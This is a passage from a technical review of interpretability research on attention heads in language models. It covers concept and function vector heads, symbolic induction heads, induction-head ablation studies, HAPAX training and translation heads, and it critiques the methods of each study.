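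The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one, and many words had several accepted translations. The character 子 alone would count as "child", although it also ends the Chinese words for "chair" and "hat". Such short answers are probably rare when the model writes ten tokens, but a longer answer could also pass if it included the right word after a wrong one. This makes the exact success rates less reliable, but it is unlikely to lead to confusion between the two output languages, because Italian and Chinese use different scripts.

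### Heads that carry a task

The concept heads did not change the language, so other components must supply it. The obvious candidates were function vector heads, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) had identified in a study of how models infer a task from examples.

Their search starts from prompts that show a task, such as a list of words with their antonyms, and end with a new word. For each head $h$ and task $t$, they average the head's output at the last position over many such prompts. They call this average $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "small", and the examples no longer show any task. Finally, they insert the average into the shuffled prompt and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

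$$P\bigl(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, with } \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\bigr) - P\bigl(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\bigr)$$

A head's score, the average indirect effect, is the mean of this difference over prompts and tasks. The highest-scoring heads are the function vector heads. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used the top 10, and in Llama-2-7b the top 20. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector for the task:

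$$v_t = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

They added this vector to the model's state while it processed a single word with no examples. They tested only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama-2-70b's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time.

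Such a vector is averaged over prompts for one task that all ask about different words, so anything specific to one word mostly cancels out and what the prompts have in common remains. The vector has much less effect when added in late layers, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a computation in later layers that finds the answer.

### Changing the language and keeping the word

Feucht and colleagues then ran the translation experiment with function vector heads in place of concept heads. They patched from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

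| Heads patched | Word in the answer | Language of the answer | Where the effect was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | From the other prompt | Unchanged | Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese |
| Function vector heads | Unchanged | From the other prompt | French–English into German–Russian |

The patching results are better evidence for two roles than the ablations, because each patch changes one part of the answer and leaves the other unchanged, which damage to a general ability to translate would not do.

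The last column of the table is a reason for caution, however, because the two clear results come from different language combinations, and no single combination shows both halves of the dissociation at full strength. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Of the three language combinations Feucht and colleagues tried with concept heads, French–English into German–Russian had the weakest effect.

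The failure with Italian also leaves it unclear what the function vector heads carried into the Russian prompt. They may have carried an instruction to write English. But English dominates the training data of these models, so the models may default to English when the signal for Russian is disrupted. Mean-ablating the function vector heads on the German–Russian prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then answered in English anyway, the patch need not have carried any information about language.

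*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) suggests another possibility. In prompts that already contained some French translations, function vectors taken from examples in Spanish pushed a model toward French answers almost as strongly as vectors taken from examples in French. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the vectors carry a general signal for a foreign language, so the prompt would determine which one. If the heads studied by Feucht and colleagues work this way, exchanging Italian for Chinese would change little, while exchanging English for Russian would change a lot. This is tentative, because Opiełka and colleagues saw the effect in models with 70 billion parameters or more and hardly at all in smaller ones like those Feucht and colleagues used.

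### Heads that belong to both groups

In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the top function vector head, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores are weakly positively correlated in each of the four models. The correlation is strongest in the Llama models, where a few heads have extreme scores.

One head can top both rankings because the scores measure different parts of its output. The function vector score uses an average over many words, so it reflects what the head writes regardless of the word. The concept copying score depends on a single word that the head has just found. A head that writes both the word and something about the task would score well on both. Because the top head is in both sets, the difference between the two patches' effects must come from the other heads.

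Removing function vector heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms, much as removing concept heads does. Feucht and colleagues argue that a model needs both the word and the task, so it fails in the same way when either is missing. They add that function vector heads help the model answer in the right language, but this cannot fully explain the damage to synonyms and antonyms, because those lists are entirely in English. For those tasks, the missing information must be about the relation between the words.

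### What function vectors carry besides the task

The function vector for a task, such as "give the opposite", can change with the format of the prompt, although the term suggests a representation of the task alone. Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations between words in three formats: lists of examples in English, the same in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, function vectors from the example lists and from the multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common.

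They also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and gave a high score to heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation. The high-scoring heads are in similar layers to the function vector heads, but the two groups are mostly different. The top 20 heads of each kind shared one head in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the 70B version.

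Opiełka and colleagues call the summed outputs of these heads "concept vectors". The name is confusing here because the vectors represent relations such as "opposite of", not the meanings of words. To compare them with function vectors, they used a prompt that showed three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and ended with "salty". Llama-3.1-70B would normally continue with the French translation. They added an antonym vector to see whether the model would write "sweet" instead.

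| Source of the antonym vector | Token raised most by the function vector | Token raised most by the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French antonym (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with this bracket, so the function vector carried the language and layout of its source along with the relation. This helps to explain how patching function vector heads could change the language of a translation.

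Concept vectors are more consistent than function vectors but weaker. They had almost no effect on a prompt without examples, and activation patching did not identify any of their heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already shows. The heads that represent a relation most abstractly are therefore not the ones that contribute most to the model carrying it out.

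### Reading meaning and spelling from the weights

Patching shows what a group of heads changes in a particular prompt. The heads' output matrices are also informative, because they determine what the heads can extract from any vector. Feucht and colleagues use sums of these matrices in their vector arithmetic and call them the concept lens and the token lens.

On their project page, they apply the concept lens to the word "cardinals", which Llama-2-7b splits into card|inals. They multiply the vector at "inals" by the lens and convert the result directly into logits. Depending on the prompt, the highest-scoring tokens relate to sports, Catholicism or birds. The heads are thus sensitive to a word's meaning in context, which its spelling alone could not provide.

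Feucht and colleagues used the concept lens to test capital cities, as in Athens − Greece + China. They put each name after "She travelled to" so that the model read it as a place. Accuracy with the lens was 80%, about the same as the model's own accuracy when given five examples. For spelling changes such as coding − code + dance, they report in their summary of the work about 80% accuracy with the token lens and about 30% without it.

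Neither lens discards any part of the vector. Each lens is the sum of eighty heads' matrices. One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, so its output varies in at most 128 independent directions, but each sum covers all 4,096 dimensions of the model's vectors. Feucht and colleagues could still cut each lens down to its 256 strongest directions without losing accuracy on the tasks they checked, so the useful information occupies about a sixteenth of the available dimensions.

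Some tasks fail for mathematical reasons. If "opposite" were a fixed difference between vectors, then "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible". A difference that equals its own negative is zero, so the two words would need identical vectors. Tasks in which many words share an answer, such as giving a word's first letter, have a similar problem. If adding the same vector to "remember" and "rabbit" produces "R" both times, the two words must have identical vectors. Other relations, such as the one between a national park and its state, may be too complex for the model to store as a simple difference. Noun plurals worked with both lenses, but turning the verb "search" into "searches" works only with the token lens, perhaps because the verb ending marks agreement with the subject and adds little meaning.

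Antonyms show why a model needs more than word meanings. Adding the same vector to every word's meaning cannot produce antonyms, but a function vector can make a model produce them because later layers do further computation. For simpler relations, the distinction between meaning and task may be less sharp. Feucht and colleagues speculate that the difference between the vectors for Athens and Greece may be the same vector that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 medium, where adding it to "Poland" led the model to "Warsaw". If so, the difference between two meanings can itself make a model perform a task. They have not compared the two vectors directly.

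### Heads that continue an abstract pattern

Another group of heads seems to carry neither a meaning nor a familiar task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B short patterns of random tokens. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the unfinished line "ks ixe". Both complete lines have the form ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts follow the rule ABB. After two complete lines, the model answered correctly 95% of the time.

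Exact induction cannot solve this, because "ks" and "ixe" are new and the earlier lines contain no example of what follows them. Matching by meaning doesn't help either, since the tokens are arbitrary. Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, each with its own heads.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within a line. At the second "iac", they attend to the first one and write which place in the line it occupies. They mostly leave out which token it is, so "iac" and "ptest" both become instances of A.
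2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete line, find that it was an A, and predict that an A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up which token is the A of the current line and promote "ks".

The causal test depends on two prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. One is the ABA prompt above. The other swaps the first two tokens of every line, giving "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". Its rule is ABB, but the answer is still "ks". Yang and colleagues patch a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the token "ks", nothing should change. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the model should now answer "ixe", which is the second item of the line in the ABA prompt. They score the shift in the logits $f$ toward that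 answer, where the star marks the patched run:

$$s = \bigl(f^*_{\text{ixe}} - f^*_{\text{ks}}\bigr) - \bigl(f_{\text{ixe}} - f_{\text{ks}}\bigr)$$

Some early heads scored highly at the ends of the complete lines, and some middle-layer heads scored highly at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues looked for retrieval heads using two ABA prompts that were identical except that the tokens in the last line were swapped. This test picked out later heads. Attention followed the predicted pattern in all three groups. Removing the top heads of any group quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had little effect until almost all were gone, though random heads would have been a fairer comparison.

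A concept head's output carries the meaning of a word into the prompt that receives it, and a function vector head's output carries a task. A symbolic induction head's output carries a variable, A or B, and the receiving prompt supplies the token that fills it. However, these tests may not justify the word "variable". Every line has three items, and the answer is always the first or the second, so a head that wrote "repeat the first item" or "repeat the second" would pass every patching test. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of their first two groups of heads still contain some information about the particular tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

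An extended version of the paper adds analogies between words and between strings of letters, along with 12 more models. The mechanism appeared in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but the results for GPT-2 were less clear.

### Whether symbolic heads are function vector heads

Olsson and colleagues had proposed that ordinary induction heads also handle abstract patterns. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing each head's symbolic score with its prefix-matching score. The correlation was only 0.13, so the heads that continue ABA patterns are mostly not the ones that copy repeated tokens. The correlation between the symbolic score and the function vector score was 0.82, and Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same set. Feucht and colleagues agree, describing the symbolic heads as function vector heads under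 another name.

The correlation of 0.82 does not show that the heads are the same in general. Yang and colleagues calculated the function vector scores on the same ABA and ABB patterns as the symbolic scores, whereas Todd and colleagues had averaged over tasks such as antonyms and translation. Both of Yang's scores therefore measure which heads can restore the same rule at the end of the same kind of prompt, so a high correlation is expected. Showing that the heads are the same in general would require calculating the function vector scores on antonyms or translation and comparing that ranking with the symbolic one.

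Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* connects function vectors to symbolic induction heads more directly, tracing the three stages in three model families. Injecting function vectors into prompts with no examples raised accuracy on the patterns to as much as 86%. The vectors could largely replace the symbolic induction stage, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. A function vector can thus do the job of a symbolic induction head's output, which is to specify what later heads should retrieve.

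Other heads carry tasks without scoring high enough to rank among the function vector heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high, as in 1 + 1 = 3. Several heads each contributed part of the instruction to add one, and in Llama-2-7b none of them were function vector heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also found heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that represent tasks but hardly overlap with the top 20 function vector heads.

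## 2024 to 2026: whether fuzzy copying depends on exact copying

The heads that carry word meanings and tasks could depend on exact copying in two ways. A trained model might need its exact-copying heads to translate or follow examples. Or a model might have to learn exact copying before it can learn anything looser, even if it hardly uses exact copying for those tasks afterwards. Removing heads from a trained model (ablation) tests only the first kind of dependence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that ablation shows what a model needs at that stage of training, but not what caused the ability to develop.

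### Removing exact-copying heads from trained models

Crosbie and Shutova found that without these heads, models lose much of their ability to learn from examples. They gave Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B a list of labelled examples and asked for the label of a new item. In one letter task, "X H X H" was labelled "Foo" because it repeats a pair, while "Z E W F" was labelled "Bar". In a word task, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". If the new item was "mango shark", they never used "mango monkey" as an example, so the model could not rely on a repeated word. The 2022 pattern-matching test did not rule out such repeats.

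They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% (about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B) and then the top 3%. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
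| Word categories, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word categories, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Removing 1% of heads lowered accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points. Removing 3% lowered it by up to 39.8 points and left accuracy on the letter tasks close to 50%, the level of guessing. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell by up to 18.2 points with 1% removed and up to 36 with 3%.

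Yin and Steinhardt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which covers twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads, which carry the task shown in the examples, hurt few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads. Removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random heads, but some heads score well as both kinds, so they repeated the experiment without removing any of the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply when the top induction heads were kept. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

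### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt attribute part of the disagreement to heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. The top 2% of each kind had no heads in common in seven of their twelve models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Even so, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude such heads, so some of the performance drop they measured may come from lost task information. Consistent with this explanation, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance on Todd and colleagues' tasks more than removing random heads, as in Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment.

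Sparing the mixed heads creates a different problem. If a mixed head helps by copying, the second experiment would miss that contribution, because it leaves both of the head's functions intact. The experiment shows that a large model can do without heads that only do induction, but the model may still rely on induction in the mixed heads. The comparison also favors function vector heads because of how the heads were selected. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for raising accuracy on 26 few-shot tasks and then tested them on 19 others, whereas they chose induction heads for where those heads attend in random text.

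The difference in tasks probably matters at least as much. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer is always a label such as "Foo" that already appears in the prompt, so a head can copy it exactly. Yin and Steinhardt say their target answers do not appear in the prompt. Both results could be right if induction heads are important for retrieving a label but much less important for producing a new word. Repeating the pattern tasks while leaving function vector heads intact would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the mixed heads.

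Crosbie and Shutova also tried to show that the induction heads they studied match by category. In these heads, they stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed others of its category. For example, a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. Blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads did about as much damage as removing those heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. They conclude that induction heads use a "fuzzy" version of matching and copying. However, the block also stopped the final colon from attending to the labels after earlier colons, and exact copying also depends on that connection. Blocking only the links between word categories would have been a better test of fuzzy matching.

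Translation bears more directly on whether fuzzy copying depends on exact copying. Ablations by Feucht and colleagues suggest that a trained model mostly does not need exact-copying heads to translate. Translation in Llama-2-7b largely survived the removal of these heads, though the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

### Heads that begin as exact copiers

The training histories of individual heads suggest the second kind of dependence, in which exact copying has to come first. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had first scored as high on induction as dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores declined as their function vector scores rose. No induction head started as a function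 vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also had high token copying scores at first. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Yin and Steinhardt also consider that such a head might keep doing induction while taking on other functions, so that its induction score falls because its attention is spread more widely. They find this harder to reconcile with their ablations, in which function vector heads with little induction still mattered a great deal. But their preferred stepping-stone explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.

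Heads also change roles often. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through the training of three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three could do induction early, within about 20 billion tokens, but the heads responsible kept changing. Some heads with a strong induction pattern lost it, and others acquired one late. If many heads start as exact copiers and later stop, some concept heads will have that history even if they didn't need to copy exactly first. To find out whether exact copying is necessary, researchers have to train a model that doesn't learn it, or learns much less of it.

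### Taking away the reward for copying

Suppressing exact copying during training is difficult because models can learn other ways to copy. Şahin and colleagues first penalized the attention pattern of induction heads. When they measured the pattern on random sequences, it was suppressed there, but the model still copied in natural text. When they measured it on the training text, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one. They also reset any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as normal training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found similar compensation in a model of the same size, where weakening some induction heads through the training data strengthened others.

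They therefore changed what the model gains from copying. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. A language model normally learns from its prediction error on every token. HAPAX ignores the error on a token $x_j$ if the same token has already followed the same neighbor earlier in the context. The set of ignored positions is

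$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ \text{for some } i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average error over the remaining positions $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If w|ax|wing appears twice, the second "w" normally still counts toward the training loss, because a different token may come before it. The second "ax" and "wing" don't count, so the model still reads them but isn't trained to predict them there.

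This rule removes the reward for copying based on one matching token and also penalizes it. The loss counts only where the pair of tokens is new, so whatever followed the current token earlier in the text is always the wrong prediction there. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably one token predicts the other. HAPAX affects both properties, since it leaves no repeated pairs in the part of the text that the model learns from.

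Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX training left out the error on 31.7% of them. A stricter variant also treated two tokens as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.3. For example, "National" with and without a leading space has a similarity of 0.84. This variant left out the error on 52.5% of the tokens.

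### Copying fell, but translation did not

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% below. Accuracy also fell on tasks that require copying from the prompt. When asked to give the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

Learning from fewer tokens does not explain HAPAX's loss of copying. Şahin and colleagues trained a control model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

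They then tested 34 abstractive tasks, whose answers the model has to produce, with five examples each. Eight of the tasks involved translating single words into English. When a task has few possible answers, the right one can still appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that kept the right answer out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded | Stricter, answer excluded |
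|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Knowledge, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Letters and capitalization (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
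| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

In the standard version, 22 tasks showed a statistically significant difference between HAPAX and the ordinary model, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28.

The second count overstates HAPAX's ability. When the right answer never appears in the examples, every answer that does appear is wrong, which helps a model that has learned not to repeat earlier text. In the sentiment task, an extreme case, all five examples are labelled "negative" if the right answer is "positive". The ordinary model got 2.7% of these right and HAPAX got 36.8%, but HAPAX got only 17.4% in the standard version. A model that ignored earlier answers would not be expected to improve when the right one is removed from the examples.

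Translation avoids this problem, because its answers are so varied that excluding them changes nothing. It is also the task for which Olsson and colleagues proposed fuzzy induction heads. HAPAX translated significantly better than the ordinary model from four of the eight languages and the stricter variant from five, and neither was significantly worse from any. From Spanish, accuracy was 7.0% for the ordinary model, 11.7% for HAPAX and 14.2% for the stricter variant. If translation depended on learning exact copying first, one would expect the ordinary model to score highest and the stricter variant lowest.

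The gains do not necessarily reflect greater knowledge of vocabulary, since the HAPAX models may just be less likely to repeat a word from the prompt. Accuracy was also low, with no model reaching 15% on any language. A pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave clearer results. Average translation accuracy was 9.6% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, and the gain was significant in seven of the eight languages.

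On other tasks, the stricter variant did much worse. It beat the ordinary model on only 7 of 24 significant comparisons in the standard version, and on 16 of 26 with the answer excluded. It still named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1% versus 29.6%), but scored zero on a test of common sense. Şahin and colleagues attribute the weaker results to losing useful training signal, since many similar tokens are not copies of each other. This is plausible, but the random control ignored only as many tokens as regular HAPAX, so it can't show how much damage losing half the signal would do alone.

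### When the abilities appear

In ordinary training, copying develops before fuzzier abilities, as two additional pairs of one-billion-parameter models show. The ordinary models' in-context learning score (the 2022 measure of how much lower loss is later in a text) peaked at 0.45 after 1,600 steps. Their accuracy on abstractive tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then began to rise.

This order does not show that copying makes the other tasks possible. The HAPAX models began to improve on those tasks at about the same time, even though their in-context learning score stayed near zero for the first 1,800 steps and then became negative. The early jump in that score is therefore not necessary for abstractive learning, at least in these models.

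When Şahin and colleagues measured the score only at positions that exact copying cannot predict, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw in 2022 probably came mostly from exact copying, which makes it poor evidence about translation. The same objection applies to Ren and colleagues' argument from timing.

### What HAPAX did not remove

HAPAX weakened exact copying without eliminating it. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Many of the remaining heads no longer work as induction heads. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. One would expect this if copying is always wrong where the loss counts.

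Some of the remaining prefix matching may not come from training for copying. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer that contained a previous-token head and patched it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores rose included two of the three that were strongest at prefix matching in the HAPAX model, which was trained from the same random weights. A head may therefore start with a slight tendency to match prefixes, which appears once previous-token information is available. Learning that information also helps models with tasks other than copying, such as assembling words from their tokens.

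A small amount of exact copying could still be enough to support fuzzy copying. The HAPAX model's accuracy on random tokens was 86% below the ordinary model's after 5,000 steps but only 66% below at the end, which suggests that it recovered some ability to copy exactly. The stricter variant copied less and translated more, so fuzzy copying seems unlikely to depend on the exact copying that remained, but the experiment cannot rule this out.

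HAPAX discourages token induction, but its training loss still provides some incentive for concept heads to develop. If a text mentions "a waxwing" and later "the waxwing", the "w" that begins the second "waxwing" still counts toward the loss because it follows a different word. A head that retrieves the whole word by its meaning can help predict that token, while a head that matches only the preceding token cannot.

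Concept heads do form in the HAPAX model, and the concept copying scores of Feucht and colleagues, when ranked, look much the same as in the ordinary model. Function vector heads form too, and removing them damages abstractive tasks. This counts against the strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which function vector heads can develop only after a period of strong induction, though induction may still be the usual route. Şahin and colleagues conclude only that the link between the two is "weaker than previously hypothesized". They do not report removing the concept heads to see whether translation suffers, which would show whether those heads do the same job as in Llama-2-7b. The 2.8-billion-parameter model would suit this test better, because it translates 25.1% of the French words correctly and so has more accuracy to lose.

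The models are small by current standards, and the main results come from one training run of each kind, though two extra runs on different hardware showed the same overall pattern. More fundamentally, changing the loss changes everything the model learns, not just its induction heads. When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, but the HAPAX models were much less affected. The researchers suggest that HAPAX training spreads in-context learning over more components. If so, the HAPAX model may translate somewhat differently, and an ordinary model could still build its fuzzy heads from exact ones even though it does not have to.

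## 2026: the heads behind sentence translation

In the experiments described so far, the model usually had to translate one word. Translating a sentence is harder because the model has to stay in one language for dozens of tokens and follow the source through changes in word order. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) searched for the heads responsible for sentence translation in open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They divided the task into writing in the right language and preserving the source's meaning.

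### Two kinds of corrupted example

Their clean prompt shows five sentences with translations and ends with a sixth sentence to translate. It contains no instruction, so the model can learn what to do only from the examples. Two kinds of corrupted prompt each remove one part of the task:

- **Language.** Correct translations into other languages, such as Hindi or Russian, replace the example translations. The examples still show translation, but not which language to write.
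- **Meaning.** Unrelated sentences in the right language replace the example translations. The examples still show which language to write, but not that the answer should match the source.

With a one-word answer, it is obvious where to patch. A sentence offers many positions, so Lasnier and colleagues fed the model the correct translation $y$ token by token, once after the clean prompt $c$ and once after the corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$. They chose the position where the two predictions differed most:

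$$i^* = \operatorname{argmax}_i\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid c,\, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c},\, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At that position, they scored each head much as Todd and colleagues had scored function vector heads. They replaced its output in the corrupted run with the head's average output over many clean prompts and recorded the rise in the log-probability of the correct token.

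The choice of position made little difference in Gemma-3-12B, where the first token or a random one worked about as well. This makes sense for language, because the first word of a translation is usually enough to identify the language. Smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

### Few heads, and some overlap

The tests covered 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. Only 5 to 10 heads stood out in each direction, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same heads across directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that restore the right language "language heads" and those that restore the meaning "translation heads". *Focusing on Language* used a different method and also reports heads that steer a model toward a particular language, in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

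Lasnier and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads for each group in Gemma-3-12B using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The index was 0.13. The groups are mostly disjoint, as they say, but they still share nearly a quarter of their heads, whereas two random groups of this size would share about 5%. The top 5% also includes many heads with little effect, so the overlap among the few heads with the largest effects would be more informative.

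### Translation without instructions

Lasnier and colleagues then tested whether these heads are enough to make a model translate. They gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence labelled as a question, followed by a blank answer, with no mention of translation. At every token the model generated, they added the average outputs of the top heads to its running state.

Steering with 1% of each kind of head gave an average score of 34.9 BLEU from English into the ten languages. BLEU measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. An instructed prompt, which asked for a translation and named the languages, scored 37.51. Lasnier and colleagues say that steering matches or outperforms the instructed prompt, but on this average it is 2.6 points lower. On MetricX, a learned measure of errors from 0 (best) to 25, the steered model scored 4.7.

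Steering only one kind of head worked less well. In the paper's five English-to-French examples, with translation heads alone, the model translated every sentence, but only two into French. Two sentences about China's carbon emissions came out in Chinese, and one about an outbreak in India came out in Spanish. With language heads alone, the model twice answered just "Vrai" ("true").

In the other three examples, however, language heads alone produced good French translations. The two kinds of head contribute different things, but the model can apparently sometimes infer the task from the language signal, perhaps because French text that directly follows an English sentence is often its translation.

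The translation heads' signals also transfer between language pairs. Lasnier and colleagues combined the language signal from one translation direction with the meaning signal from another, and translation quality stayed about the same, except when Wolof was involved. They also converted the signals from Gemma-3-4B directly into tokens. The language signal for French gave "French" and "Quebec", and the one for Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The meaning signal gave tokens in many scripts, with no obvious theme.

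### Unequal effects of removing the heads

To test whether the heads are necessary, Lasnier and colleagues restored the instruction and set the heads' outputs to zero. Removing as few as 1% of heads seriously damaged translation, but which kind of head mattered more depended on the translation direction.

| Direction | Language heads removed | Translation heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| From English | Quality collapses, and the model mixes several languages in one sentence | Quality falls gradually, and the model often repeats the source or translates badly |
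| Into English | Quality falls gradually, and the model still writes English | Quality collapses, but the model still writes English |

They attribute the difference to the amount of English in the training data, which makes English the model's default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages. Removing random heads did not have these effects. Zeroing a head can exaggerate its importance, but that would not easily explain why the pattern reverses with the translation direction.

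When Gemma-3-12B lost the language signal, it mixed languages rather than writing plain English. This is also weak evidence that the function vector heads in the 2025 patching experiment carried an instruction to write English, rather than only disrupting the signal for Russian. The evidence is weak because the models and interventions differ.

### Two senses of "translation head"

The translation heads of Lasnier and colleagues differ in kind from the one Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. The 2022 head attends to the foreign word that matches the next word of the translation, so its output can depend on that word. Lasnier and colleagues identified their heads using activity averaged over many sentences, so their method cannot detect a signal specific to a single sentence.

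In the steering experiment, the added signal was the same whether the model had to translate a sentence about a naval blockade or one about *The Simpsons*. The signal could make the model preserve the source's meaning, but the content had to come from the rest of the model. In this respect, both language heads and translation heads resemble function vector heads more than concept heads, though some may also add information about the current sentence.

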